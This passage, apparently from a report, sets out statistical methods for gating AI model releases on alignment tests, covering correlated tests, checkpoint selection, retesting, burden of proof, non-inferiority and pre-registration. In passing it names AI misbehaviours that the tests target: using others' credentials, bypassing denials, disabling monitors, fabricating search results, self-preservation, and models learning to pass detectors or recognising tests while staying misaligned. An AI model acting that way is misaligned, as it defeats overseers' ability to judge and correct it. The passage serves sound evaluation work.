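A developer can also reduce false alarms by letting a candidate fail a few tests. Pollanen analyses a gate that releases a candidate if it passes at least r of k tests, all imperfect measures of the same requirement. The per-test miss rate, p, is the probability that an unacceptable candidate passes a given test, and the per-test false-alarm rate, η, is the probability that an acceptable candidate fails it.

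Tests also tend to err together, because a flaw that escapes one is likely to escape similar ones. Pollanen represents this by giving each candidate a hidden score on each test j:

S_j = √ρ × θ + √(1 − ρ) × ε_j.

The factor θ is drawn once per candidate and shared by all the tests, while ε_j is drawn separately for each test. Both are standard normal. The candidate passes if its score exceeds a cut-off, which is set separately for good and bad candidates to produce the stated error rates. For a bad candidate, θ measures how hard its flaw is for the whole suite to detect. Here ρ is the correlation between tests, whereas the earlier correlation was between runs of a single scenario.

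Averaging over θ gives the probability q that a bad candidate clears the gate and the probability σ that a good one does. If there are Ω bad candidates for each good one, the probability that a candidate that clears the gate is acceptable, which Pollanen calls precision and treats as the gate's reliability, is

1 / (1 + Ω × q/σ).

Pollanen's main example has a per-test miss rate of 30%, a per-test false-alarm rate of 5%, 100 bad candidates for each good one, and a reliability target of 99%. The formula then requires q/σ to be no more than about 0.000101. If a candidate must pass all of eight independent tests, q is 0.3^8, or 0.000066, and σ is 0.95^8, or 0.66, so the gate just meets the target. The table shows how many tests a pass-all gate needs as the tests become more correlated.

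| Correlation between tests | Tests needed for 99% reliability | Good candidates kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.2 | 26 | 43% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.4 | 377 | 18% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

At a correlation of 0.5, the gate releases slightly fewer than one in ten good models. Adding tests to a gate that requires models to pass every test can reach any reliability target below 100%, but the share of good models that pass it keeps falling towards zero.

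Pollanen proves that if test results are equally correlated for good and bad candidates, requiring more passes always raises reliability. He recommends the most lenient gate that meets the reliability target, because it keeps the most good candidates. With 20 independent tests, requiring 15 passes meets the target and keeps nearly every good candidate, while requiring all 20 keeps only 36% of them. At a correlation of 0.1, the gate must require 19 passes, and it keeps 74% of good candidates. At 0.3, even requiring all 20 gives a reliability of only 86%.

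Pollanen calculated these figures for chosen parameters and did not measure them on any real gate. The number of tests needed depends heavily on the assumed ratio of 100 bad candidates to one good one. If half the candidates were good, reaching 99% reliability would take four independent tests instead of eight.

### Misjudging the correlation

In Pollanen's worked case, a training sweep produces 500 checkpoints (saved versions of a model), of which about ten are acceptable. The team has 12 tests with the same error rates as before and assumes a correlation of 0.2 without measuring it. The table shows the results if the true correlation is 0.2 and if it is 0.4.

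| Passes required | True correlation | Good checkpoints kept | Expected bad checkpoints cleared | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 of 12 | 0.2 | 62% | 0.4 | 94% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.2 | 86% | 2.3 | 79% |
| 12 of 12 | 0.4 | 69% | 4.3 | 62% |
| 11 of 12 | 0.4 | 86% | 12.8 | 40% |

No gate with 12 tests reaches 99% reliability, even if the team's assumption is correct. If the true correlation is 0.4, a gate that requires every test to pass approves about ten times as many bad checkpoints as the team expected. Its reliability is 32 percentage points lower than expected, a drop about twice as large as that from allowing one failed test. Reaching 99% reliability would then take 216 tests instead of 22.

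Published correlations between alignment tests vary widely. Jagadeesh and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.107 across OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5. *Pressure Reveals Character* (Petrova and Burden, 2026) reports an average of 0.540 among 37 behaviours in 24 models from nine developers. The choice of models may explain some of the gap. Petrova and Burden's models passed between 43% and 90% of scenarios, and large differences in overall quality push all the scores up or down together. Petrova and Burden also used one judge model, whereas the evaluations in Jagadeesh and colleagues' study had different designs and graders.

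Neither average can be used as ρ. Pollanen's correlation applies within the good candidates or within the bad ones, and an estimate that pools the two groups also reflects the difference between them. To estimate ρ, the team needs to know which of its past candidates were acceptable.

With enough labelled candidates, the team could count how often known bad ones pass the gate instead of using the model. Pollanen calculates how many bad candidates this would take for 95% confidence in 99% reliability, if the team picks from a shortlist of 20 gates and there are 100 bad candidates for each good one. If the gate is known to keep at least 30% of good candidates, the team needs about 221,000 bad ones, and the gate must reject them all. If it keeps only 9.7%, the team needs about 682,000. Checkpoints from one training run don't count as separate candidates because they resemble one another.

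The same method would need fewer bad models, but still about 455, if half the candidates were good and a single gate, chosen beforehand, passed at least 80% of the good ones. AuditBench, the collection of models with planted faults, has 56, and none of them came from a developer's real candidates.

### Behaviours that may be averaged

Forgiving a failed test is reasonable only if the tests measure the same thing. For example, a model could be required to pass two out of three tests of whether it invents search results. Pollanen says that each mandatory requirement should have its own check that a model must pass. A model that steals credentials should therefore fail even if it never invents search results.

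Averaging across behaviours raises the same problem. If a model misbehaves at a rate of 0.2% on 19 behaviours and 2% on the twentieth, its average rate is 0.29%. The invented gate accepts up to 0.3%, so the model passes even though its rate on the twentieth behaviour is twice the unacceptable rate.

Correlation between tests can help decide which ones to average, but it isn't enough. *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) compared nine safety benchmarks and found that many were barely correlated with the others. Three tests of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards, were strongly correlated, so the paper averaged them and kept the rest separate.

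Petrova and Burden found that a single factor accounted for 60% of the variation across their 37 behaviours, and suggest that developers might test fewer behaviours and treat them as proxies for the rest. Self-preservation was the exception, as it correlated slightly negatively with the general factor. If a model's self-preservation score fell from best to worst, 5 to 1, an equal-weight average of all 37 behaviours would fall by only about 0.11 points. The factor may not be stable with only 24 models, but a gate that used the general score as a proxy would rely on a pattern with one known exception.

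Some behaviours are so rare that testing for each one separately has little power. Drug trials handle this by counting a heart attack, stroke or death as one combined outcome. A developer could likewise group using another person's credentials, bypassing a denial and disabling a monitor into a single outcome, "unauthorised action". Five faults at 0.2% each would add up to about 1%, which the hypothetical gate can detect. The FDA accepts combined outcomes when the parts are of similar importance, but warns that a good overall result can hide harm in the most serious part. A developer therefore needs to check each part as well, and to set a separate limit for any behaviour it would not tolerate at the combined rate.

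### Choosing the best of several checkpoints

A gate with a 5% miss rate can still have a high chance of passing at least one unacceptable model if it tests enough of them. If a developer tests ten unacceptable checkpoints and the outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Checkpoints from one training run, tested on the same scenarios, will tend to pass or fail together, which lowers this chance. If all ten always had the same result, the chance would be 5%.

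Picking the model with the best score also makes that model look better than it is. Ten checkpoints that all misbehave in 1% of trials would average about 13 failures each in 1,312 trials, but the luckiest of the ten would typically have about eight, for a measured failure rate of 0.6%.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated this on Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard on which people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Some companies could test several versions privately and publish only the best, and Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

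The distortion is small when the checkpoints differ by much more than the noise. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) chose among eight training checkpoints by how often each correctly reported its own hidden behaviour. To check for bias, the study split its 100 prompts in half at random 200 times, chose the best checkpoint on one half and scored it on the other. The scores on the held-out halves matched the published ones in every setting. A developer can easily run this check on its own data, but if the misbehaviour is rare, each half might contain only a few failures.

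### Testing again until something passes

A developer that doesn't like a result can run the test again. If the gate passes an unacceptable model 5% of the time, five independent attempts give that model a 23% chance of passing at least once. Pharmaceutical laboratories call this practice "testing into compliance", which Outsourcing-Pharma's *New FDA guidance for out-of-specification test results* (2006) describes as responding to a bad result only by running more tests until one comes out right. PharmTech's *FDA's new guidance for industry* reports that the FDA called it "unscientific and objectionable". If an investigation finds no laboratory error that would invalidate the first result, a drug company must report all the results.

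A second run is still useful if the developer counts the results of both. Releasing the model if it passes either of two runs gives a miss rate of almost 10% and a false-alarm rate of 0.25%. If the developer instead plans both runs from the start and applies a single limit of 15 failures to all 2,624 trials, both error rates are about 1%.

Retraining after a failure is different because the developer then tests a new model. An Alignment Forum post, *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*, describes a hypothetical developer with a list of training ideas, a tenth of which produce an aligned model. The developer's test passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea at random, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned, the same as if it had been the only one tested. If the developer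 instead trains the model to pass the test, a misaligned model may learn to pass while remaining misaligned. The post puts the chance that a model trained this way is aligned at about 10%, the same as with no test.

The benefit of training a new model after a failed test depends on how many alignment ideas work and how much more likely aligned models are to pass. If only 1% of ideas produce an aligned model, and aligned models are twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

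A reader of the post objected that the ideas probably succeed or fail together. This makes repeated attempts more dangerous. Suppose there is an even chance that a fifth of the ideas work and an even chance that none do. A model that passes on the first attempt is still aligned half the time. But a developer that keeps trying until a model passes will always end up with one to release, even if none of its ideas work, so the chance that the released model is aligned falls to about 35%. A long run of failures is therefore evidence against the model that finally passes, and anyone judging the release needs to know how many attempts failed first.

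Real developers do something between the post's two strategies, since they use the failures to decide what to fix. A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, argues that training objectives already contain many rough measures of alignment, so developers have to choose which measures to train on and which to hold in reserve. How well they can still measure alignment after training depends on the measures they reserved.

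### Confirmation on fresh scenarios

The simplest way to correct for selection is to test the chosen model again on scenarios that were not used to train or choose it. If all ten checkpoints are unacceptable, the one with the best score has a 5% chance of passing an independent second test, whatever it scored on the first. Since there is a 40% chance that at least one checkpoint passes the first test, the chance of releasing a bad model is about 2%. The second score is also an unbiased estimate of the chosen model's failure rate on such scenarios. However, a good model must now pass two tests, which raises its false-alarm rate from 5% to nearly 10%.

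The second test needs new scenarios, because rerunning the first set would leave out the same situations. It also gives less protection with repeated use. If the chosen checkpoint fails and the developer keeps submitting others, the chance that at least one of ten bad checkpoints passes the second test is again about 40%.

The second set of scenarios must also be as demanding as the first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a misalignment rate of 20% on a selected set of questions but 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance, and attributes the gap to selection. A developer that screened its checkpoints with provocative scenarios and then retested the best one with ordinary scenarios could see a similar drop even if the model had not improved. The developer can avoid this by writing all the scenarios together and splitting them at random before the first test.

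## Choosing the threshold and who must prove what

Suppose a developer will accept a misbehaviour rate of at most 1%, and its new model fails 3 of 400 independent trials. The estimated rate is 0.75%, but the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.15% to 2.2%, so the true rate may be well below the limit or more than double it.

### The same data under two rules

The interval extends both below and above 1%, so a developer that releases a model unless the test shows it is unsafe will release this one, while a developer that holds a model until the test shows it is safe will hold it.

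With 400 trials, the whole interval lies above 1% only if the model fails at least nine times, and below 1% only if it never fails. If it fails one to eight times, it is therefore released under one rule and held under the other.

| True failure rate | Chance of release if the test must show the model is unsafe | Chance of release if the test must show the model is safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | over 99.9% | 30% |
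| 1% | 98% | 1.8% |
| 2% | 59% | 0.03% |

The EU's code of practice puts the burden of proof on the developer. According to the Future of Life Institute's online copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, signatories may proceed only if they have determined that the risks are acceptable. They must include a safety margin that allows for tests that fail to bring a behaviour out and for the past accuracy of similar assessments. But the developer makes the determination, and the code sets no confidence level. A developer could argue that an estimate of 0.75% is acceptable and that the gap between 0.75% and 1% is its safety margin.

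### Release, hold or test further

A gate can also return "inconclusive" when the data are too weak to support a pass or a fail. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026), a framework for testing AI agents, gives a pass if the whole confidence interval is on the right side of the threshold, a fail if it is all on the wrong side, and "inconclusive" otherwise. In one example, an agent must succeed at least 85% of the time and succeeds in 90% of trials. That result is inconclusive after 50 or 100 trials and a pass after 200.

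If the model with 3 failures in 400 trials kept failing 0.75% of the time, the top of the interval would drop below 1% only after roughly 6,000 trials. The developer can't recalculate an ordinary interval after every batch and stop when the result is favorable, because each extra check adds another chance of error.

Bhardwaj's solution is Wald's sequential probability ratio test, which allows for repeated looks at the results. In the invented gate, the test tracks the odds that the model's failure rate is 1% rather than 0.3%. Each failure multiplies these odds by 3.3, and each trial without a failure lowers them by about 0.7%. The developer blocks the model if the odds rise 19-fold and releases it if they fall 19-fold, which keeps both error rates at about 5% or less. A model with no failures is released after 418 trials, and each failure adds about 172 trials to that number. On average,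 the test takes about 800 trials for an acceptable model and 600 for an unacceptable one, compared with 1,312 for a fixed test with similar error rates.

Bhardwaj sends models with inconclusive results to manual review, on the grounds that teams may prefer human oversight to blocking every deployment. His software also lets a team treat an inconclusive result as a warning instead of a failure, so the release can go ahead. In the 400-trial example, about 96% of models with a 1% failure rate and 70% of those with a 0.3% rate would get an inconclusive result. If reviewers usually approve these models, the gate in effect releases models unless they are shown to be unsafe.

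Capping the number of trials makes this worse. For routine software updates, Bhardwaj recommends at most 30 trials per scenario, which is enough to detect a drop of 15 percentage points. If the hypothetical gate had the same cap, no model could qualify for release, and over 99% of both acceptable and unacceptable models would get an inconclusive result.

To keep results in the middle zone from passing by default, the developer has to hold the model while testing continues, and decide beforehand how many trials to run and what happens if the result is still unclear after them. The natural choice then is to keep holding the model, since it hasn't met the standard. In a similar case, where no available gate reaches the reliability target, Pollanen's method classifies the target as infeasible, and he argues that a team that releases anyway should explicitly accept a lower standard.

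### Deriving the threshold from costs

A developer can also choose the threshold by comparing the losses from each kind of mistake. Kaur defines the loss ratio, L, as the loss from deploying an unsafe model (a miss) divided by the loss from delaying a safe one (a false alarm). Releasing has the lower expected loss when the probability that the model is unsafe, multiplied by the loss from a miss, is less than the probability that it is safe, multiplied by the loss from a false alarm. The odds that the model is unsafe, given the test result, must therefore be below 1/L.

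The odds after the test are the prior odds, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how probable the result is from an unsafe model divided by how probable it is from a safe one. The developer should therefore release the model if the likelihood ratio is at most

τ = 1 / (L × O₀).

This formula also determines the burden of proof. If L × O₀ is above 1, the developer should hold the model until the test provides evidence of safety. If it is below 1, the developer should release the model unless the test provides evidence of danger.

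Kaur gives the example of a regulator who considers a miss 100 times as bad as a delay (a loss ratio of 100) and thinks the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test must then cut the odds that the model is unsafe by a factor of 100. If a safe model fails half as often as an unsafe one, this takes 915 trials without a failure when the unsafe model's failure rate is 1%, 9,204 when it is 0.1%, and 92,097 when it is 0.01%. The loss ratio affects the number of trials much less than the failure rate does. At an unsafe failure rate of 1%, a loss ratio of 10 would require 458 trials and a loss ratio of 1,000 would require 1,372.

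The invented gate needs 654 clean trials for the same hundredfold cut, because its two rates are further apart. The loss ratio also affects how many failures a larger test should allow. For the gate with 1,184 trials, a loss ratio of 100 (one miss is as bad as 100 delays) and even odds lower the limit from six failures to three. This cuts the miss rate from 5% to about 0.25% but raises the false-alarm rate from 7% to about 47%, so the gate stops almost half of all acceptable models. A developer that finds that many false alarms intolerable either doesn't believe its loss ratio or needs to run more trials.

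### When nobody knows the costs or the odds

One objection is that nobody knows the numbers needed to calculate a threshold. The harm from a misbehaving model depends on who uses it and how soon somebody notices the problem, and there is no agreed way to estimate the probability that a new model is unacceptable. A precise threshold calculated from guesses might only make the guesses look scientific.

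The developer can instead state a range for each number and check whether the decision changes. The table shows how many failures to allow in 1,184 trials for various loss ratios and prior probabilities that the model is unacceptable.

| Loss ratio | 5% prior probability | 20% prior probability | 50% prior probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 7 | 6 | 4 |
| 100 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 3 | 2 | 1 |

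Under every assumption in the table, a model with zero or one failure should be released and a model with eight or more should be held. From two to seven failures, the decision depends on the assumptions, so people can debate those rather than the test. With four failures, for instance, the model should be released if the loss ratio is 10 but held if it is 1,000. A tenfold change in the loss ratio moves the limit by only about two failures, so even rough estimates of the ratio are useful.

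The range still has to be wide enough to include the true values. Pollanen points out that checking a grid of plausible values is a sensitivity analysis, and provides a guarantee only if there is good reason to think the grid contains them. The table also assumes that the model's rate is either 0.3% or 1%, that trials are independent, and that grading is perfect. Some of those assumptions may matter more than the loss ratio.

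### When the prior does most of the work

A low prior probability that a model is unacceptable can justify releasing it even when the test adds little evidence. Suppose the developer puts that probability at 1.5% and the loss ratio at 100. Before testing, holding the model is slightly better than releasing it. A run of 100 clean trials halves the odds that the model is unacceptable, which makes release the better choice. The public may hear that the model passed its alignment evaluation, although most of the developer's confidence came from the prior.

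A low prior can outweigh a bad result. In the invented gate, 3 failures in 400 trials multiply the odds that the model has the 1% rate rather than the 0.3% rate by 2.3. If the probability of the 1% rate was 0.4% before the test, it is 0.9% afterward, and a developer with a loss ratio of 100 should still release the model.

The reasoning is valid if the prior is right, but such a low prior is hard to justify. A developer would need roughly 750 acceptable releases in a row to lower the 95% upper limit on the share of bad ones to 0.4%. Without that record, the developer would have to rely on other evidence, such as how it trained the model or how the model behaved in internal use, and must not count it again after the test. The prior also depends on where the candidate came from. In Pollanen's example of a training sweep, only 2% of the checkpoints are acceptable. With that prior and a loss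 ratio of 100, the invented gate would require 1,206 clean trials instead of 654.

Kaur wants developers to report the threshold, the loss ratio and prior odds used to set it, and the likelihood ratio that the test achieved. Readers could then see whether the decision to release depended more on the test or the prior, and could redo the calculation with a different prior.

### No worse than the previous model

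Some developers may find it easier to compare a model with its predecessor than to defend an absolute limit. A non-inferiority test, a method from drug research, requires evidence that the new model is not worse than the old one by more than a chosen margin, so the burden of proof is on the developer. If the test is too small, the uncertainty about the difference will extend beyond the margin, and the model will not pass.

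The margin largely determines how many trials are needed. Suppose that the old and new models both misbehave in 0.3% of trials. To have an 80% chance of showing that the new one is at most 0.3 percentage points worse, with a 5% chance of wrongly passing a model that is exactly that much worse, the developer needs about 4,100 trials per model. With a margin of 0.1 points, it needs about 37,000. This gives developers a reason to choose a generous margin. *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation* describes the same worry about drug trials. Regulators there base one margin on how much of the old drug's benefit the new one must preserve and another on what loss would be clinically acceptable, and use the narrower one.

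Non-inferiority tests are also easier to pass when they are insensitive. *Through the looking glass* explains that a medical trial that can't distinguish a good drug from a bad one will tend to find no difference, which counts as success. Suppose the old model misbehaves in 0.3% of trials and the new one in 1%, but the grader catches only a fifth of failures. The measured difference would be about 0.14 percentage points instead of 0.7, which is within a margin of 0.3. European drug regulators suggest including a placebo group where that is ethical. A developer can do something similar by checking that a positive control fails the same test.

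The old model must also be good enough to serve as a standard. If the limit is a 1% failure rate, a new model isn't acceptable just because it is no worse than an old one that fails 2% of the time. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) therefore requires a new agent to pass a paired test against the previous version and also to obey every safety rule in all of three to five repeated runs of each test case. The second requirement is strict. With 100 cases and five runs of each, an agent that breaks a rule in 0.3% of runs would pass only about 22% of the time, assuming the runs are independent. A developer could keep both requirements but replace the demand for perfection with a limit chosen by weighing its consequences.

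The EU code applies a version of non-inferiority when it lets a developer skip some requirements, including outside evaluation, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a safe reference model. In the Future of Life Institute's copy of the text, the new model's capability scores must be no higher than the reference's, within a negligible margin of error. For propensities, the code requires only that there be no known difference that could foreseeably cause a material increase in risk. A developer that has barely tested for deception may not know of any difference, although the code also requires a safety margin wide enough to account for uncertainty.

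### Drift across successive releases

Small permitted losses can add up. If drug B is slightly worse than drug A, and drug C is slightly worse than drug B, then B and C may each pass a non-inferiority trial even if C is much worse than A. Clinical statisticians call this biocreep. Beryl and Vach (2011), in *Is there a danger of “biocreep” with non-inferiority trials?*, describe it as a cycle in which a slightly inferior treatment becomes the standard for the next trial.

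Suppose a developer's first model misbehaves in 0.3% of trials, and each new model may be up to 0.1 percentage points worse than the last. If ten successive releases each use the full margin, the rate rises to 1.3%, above the unacceptable rate, even though each release stayed within the margin. If the margin is instead relative, and each model may misbehave up to 20% more often than the last, the rate would reach about 1.9% after ten releases that use the full margin.

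Those are worst cases, because a test with a 5% error rate will seldom pass a model that is worse by the full margin. But if the test also has an 80% chance of passing an equally good model, it will pass one that is worse by half the margin about a third of the time. Ten such declines would raise the rate from 0.3% to 0.8%. A developer that tests several candidates for each release has several chances to pass a slightly worse one.

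Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) simulated repeated updates to diagnostic software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. Each proposed update was 2.5 percentage points worse on either sensitivity (the share of ill patients the software detects) or specificity, and 1.25 points better on the other. The approval rule tolerated a drop of up to five points. When each update was compared only with the latest approved version, sensitivity fell from 0.788 to 0.715 over about ten approved versions, and specificity fell by a similar amount. When every update was compared with the original version, sensitivity ended at 0.779.

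It is less clear how often biocreep occurs in practice. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of ten drug trials and found that it was rare unless a drug's effect changed from one trial to the next. However, they counted only the approval of useless or harmful drugs as biocreep, not smaller losses of effectiveness. In one simulation where drug effects changed, the share of patients who could benefit from any of the drugs fell steadily from 95% to 45%, which would make good and bad drugs harder to tell apart. Alignment tests could lose sensitivity in a similar way if each generation of models recognised more of the scenarios as tests.

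The simplest remedy is to compare every new model with the same fixed reference. In the example with a margin of 0.1 points, the permitted rate would then stay at 0.4% however many models the developer released. *A victim of its own progress* similarly recommends basing margins for migraine drugs at least partly on the original placebo-controlled trials. An AI developer has to keep the reference model available and rerun it alongside each candidate, because its old score may come from easier scenarios or a different grader.

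A fixed reference becomes too lenient once models improve. If a later model misbehaves in only 0.05% of trials, its successor could be eight times worse and still meet a limit of 0.4%. Feng and colleagues found this problem when they simulated updates that improved at first and then alternately declined and recovered. When they compared each update only with the original, the final sensitivity was 0.749. It was 0.799 when they required each update to match every previously approved version, a policy that also prevented most of the decline in the first simulation.

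That stricter policy slows some good updates. It also settles which earlier model a release is compared with, a choice that would have determined the result for Mythos 5.1. The developer only has to choose how much decline from its best model it will accept.

### Severity and the number of uses

A limit of 1% says little about harm until the developer knows how often the situation arises and what a failure does. The expected number of events is

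N × s × p,

where N is the number of tasks, s is the share of tasks that present an opportunity to misbehave, and p is the failure rate when they do.

Suppose that the model with 3 failures in 400 trials was tested on tasks where it could find a colleague's password. Suppose also that it will perform 100 million tasks a year, and that one in 1,000 will give it the same opportunity. At the estimated failure rate of 0.75%, it would use a password without authorisation about 750 times a year, with a 95% interval of about 150 to 2,200. If the failure rate in real use differs from the rate in the test, these numbers change in proportion.

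The developer can also start with the number of events it would tolerate and calculate a limit from that. The figures below are invented and again assume 100 million tasks a year.

| Behaviour | Events tolerated per year | Limit per task | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims to have run a search that failed | 1,000,000 | 1% | 299 |
| Uses another person's credentials | 10,000 | 0.01% | about 30,000 |
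| Permanently deletes a user's data | 100 | 0.0001% | about 3 million |

The trial counts assume that the test uses ordinary tasks. If only one task in 1,000 presents an opportunity to use someone's credentials, the limit of 0.01% of all tasks corresponds to 10% of the tasks that do. The developer could check this with 29 clean trials that all present the opportunity. A targeted test needs far fewer trials, but the developer has to know what share of ordinary tasks present the opportunity. If the true share is one in 100, the limit falls to 1%, and 29 clean trials are far too few.

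A larger launch doesn't necessarily raise the loss ratio, because a miss harms more people but a delay also deprives more people of a better model. The ratio does rise if the harm falls on outsiders who gain nothing from the model, or if the harm can't be undone once the developer notices. A larger launch also justifies a larger test, because the trials cost the same no matter how many people use the model.

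The expected number of events doesn't show whether they would be spread out or clustered. Copies of one model share its faults, so a change in a common tool could trigger thousands of failures within an hour. The EU code lists features that contribute to systemic risk, including a model's reach and a harm's speed, reversibility and potential to set off other harms.

For severe behaviour, a developer can lower the number of uses instead of trying to prove an extremely low rate. If it first releases the model for one million tasks and tolerates 100 permanent deletions, the limit is 0.01%, which takes about 30,000 clean trials to support instead of 3 million. Records from this release can then help support a larger one if the early users give the model similar tasks and permissions. The developer can also change what the model can do, for example by requiring a person to confirm every deletion.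 The limit for attempted deletions can then be higher, to the extent that people read what they confirm.

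## Recording the rule in advance and acting on a veto

Pre-registration means recording the test, the threshold and the decision rule before anyone sees a result. It makes it harder for a developer to judge good and bad results by different standards. Suppose a gate allows seven failures and a model has nine. The people who want to release the model will look harder for faults in the test than they would have after seven failures, and they may find some, because two of the nine failed scenarios may have been unfair.

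### What to write down

Kaur traces the requirement for large, pre-registered drug trials to disasters such as thalidomide, which came after regulators had taken a lack of observed harm in small trials as evidence of safety. Pre-registration may also have changed trial results. In 2015, Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin compared large heart-disease trials funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 showed a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with only two of the 25 published later, when researchers registered the main outcome in advance. Ordinary care also improved over those decades, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

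For the invented gate, the record might look like this.

| Item | Entry for the invented gate | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Using, or trying to use, another person's credentials without permission | Reporting whichever behaviour came out well |
| Model version | One checkpoint, identified by a digital fingerprint of its files, with its launch system prompt, tools and safeguards | Releasing a version that nobody tested |
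| Scenarios | 1,312 drawn at random from 2,624; an outside evaluator holds the rest | Choosing easy scenarios |
| Elicitation effort | Default reasoning setting, one obstacle per task, no search for provoking prompts | Trying less hard when a launch is at stake |
| Grader | A named model, rubric and cut-off; two people check every flag | Switching to a more lenient grader |
| Unit of analysis | One run of one scenario | Counting repeats as independent trials |
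| Sample size | 1,312 trials | Taking comfort from a small test |
| Stopping rule | Nobody sees the count until the last trial ends | Stopping at a lucky moment |
| Threshold | Eight or more failures stop the model | Moving the limit to fit the count |
| Exclusions | Only runs that crash before the obstacle appears; the next scenario in a fixed order replaces each one | Discarding inconvenient failures |
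| Who decides | The head of safety applies the rule; only a board committee can override it, in writing | Negotiating after a failure |

Small changes to these entries can matter a lot. If the developer raises the limit from seven failures to ten after seeing nine, the chance of passing an unacceptable model is about 24% instead of 5%.

It is easy to exclude the wrong runs. Drug trials usually count every patient in the group they were randomly assigned to, including those who stopped taking the drug, because patients may drop out when a drug harms them. Similarly, an agent may take a password and then get stuck in a loop, so a developer that discards unfinished runs will discard some of the runs in which the model misbehaved. The example therefore excludes a run only if it ends before the model has had a chance to misbehave.

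Kaur's reporting template has 22 fields, which a developer would complete for each model and each category of harm. Several can be filled in before the test, including the elicitation procedure, the unit of a trial and the number of trials. Kaur insists that the minimum detectable effect, the smallest problem the test is meant to find, be set in advance, because a developer that chooses it afterwards can make almost any test sound powerful. The gate of 100 trials, for example, looks weak against a 1% failure rate but very strong against a 5% one. The template was designed for weighing a result, and it has no field for the stopping rule, the exclusions or the person who decides. A developer that wants to commit to acting on the result has to add them.

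The developer may still use data to choose its gate. Pollanen's method of trying a shortlist of gates on past candidates remains valid if the developer corrects for the length of the shortlist, but the developer must choose the gate before seeing any results from the new model.

### When to stop counting

A researcher who tests for an effect that doesn't exist, using the usual 5% standard, has a 5% chance of finding one. If the researcher checks five times at even intervals as the data come in and stops at the first significant result, the chance rises to about 14%, or about 19% with ten checks.

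The same thing happens at the invented gate. A developer could check the results after 299, 628, 913, 1,184 and 1,312 trials, and release the model the first time it has at most 0, 2, 4, 6 or 7 failures respectively. A model with a 1% failure rate has about a 5% chance of meeting any given limit, but about a 13% chance of meeting at least one of them and being released.

Drug researchers who want to check results before a trial ends use stricter significance thresholds for every check. With five checks, a threshold of about 1.6% each time keeps the overall false positive rate at 5%, though the trial may need up to 23% more patients. Another scheme makes it nearly impossible to stop at the first checks and sets a threshold of about 4% at the last, which adds only about 3% to the trial's maximum size. An independent committee usually does the checks so that the company running the trial doesn't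 know the interim results.

Wald's sequential test allows a look at the results after every trial and cuts the invented gate from 1,312 trials to an average of about 600 to 800. It stops once the odds that the model is unacceptable have risen or fallen 19-fold, which is the chance of a correct decision (95%) divided by the chance of an error (5%).

The drawback is that the length of the test isn't known in advance. A model that fails 0.6% of the time gives evidence both for and against release, so testing it takes about 1,200 trials on average and sometimes more than 3,000. A developer with a launch date will want to cap the number of trials, which changes the error rates unless the design allows for the cap. The order of the scenarios also matters, because if the easy ones come first, a bad model may pass before it reaches the hard ones. The measured failure rate is biased too, since a test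 that stops early in favor of release has usually stopped when the model looked good.

Anytime-valid methods go further and let the developer stop for any reason or continue past the planned end. They can be understood as a bet against the claim that the model fails at least 1% of the time. The developer starts with one dollar. Each clean trial multiplies the stake by about 1.007, and each failure multiplies it by 0.3. If the true failure rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because 0.99 × 1.00707 + 0.01 × 0.3 = 1. If the rate is higher, the developer loses money on average. Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the stake in a fair or losing bet of this kind has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. A developer that releases the model only if the stake reaches 20 dollars therefore has at most a 5% chance of releasing an unacceptable model, however often it checks the results.

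With this bet, a model with no failures is released after 426 trials, almost the same number as under Wald's test. About half of the models with a 0.3% failure rate would be released within 600 trials. About 14% would still be unreleased after 1,312 trials, whereas the fixed test of that size would have blocked only 5%. But the developer can keep testing those models, which the fixed test doesn't allow.

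A fixed sample is easier to explain and check, and running fewer trials is hardly worth the trouble when each one is a chat reply that costs a fraction of a cent. If the trials are agent tasks that run for hours, however, saving 500 of them may make an otherwise impractical test feasible.

### Vetoes based on a rate and on a single failure

Some people would stop a release after any failure at all. Kaur calculates when one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run would have been. For a test of n trials that compares an unacceptable rate with an acceptable rate r times as high, the two are equally strong when the unacceptable rate is about

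ln(1/r) / (2n(1 − r)).

With 520 prompts and r equal to one half, this threshold is 0.13%. If the worse rate is below it, one failure is stronger evidence than a clean run. At 0.1%, for example, a failure raises the odds of the worse rate by a factor of 1.54, while a clean run lowers them by a factor of 1.3. Above 0.13%, a clean run is the stronger evidence. From about 0.27% upwards, a single failure counts in the model's favour, because a bad model would have failed more often.

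In the hypothetical gate, one failure is stronger evidence for the 1% failure rate than zero failures would be against it only if the test has fewer than about 86 trials. At 172 trials, one failure favors neither rate. At 1,312 trials, one failure lowers the odds of the 1% rate about 3,000-fold, yet a zero-failure rule would still block the model, as it would 98% of acceptable models. A veto based on a failure rate therefore has to wait until all the trials are finished.

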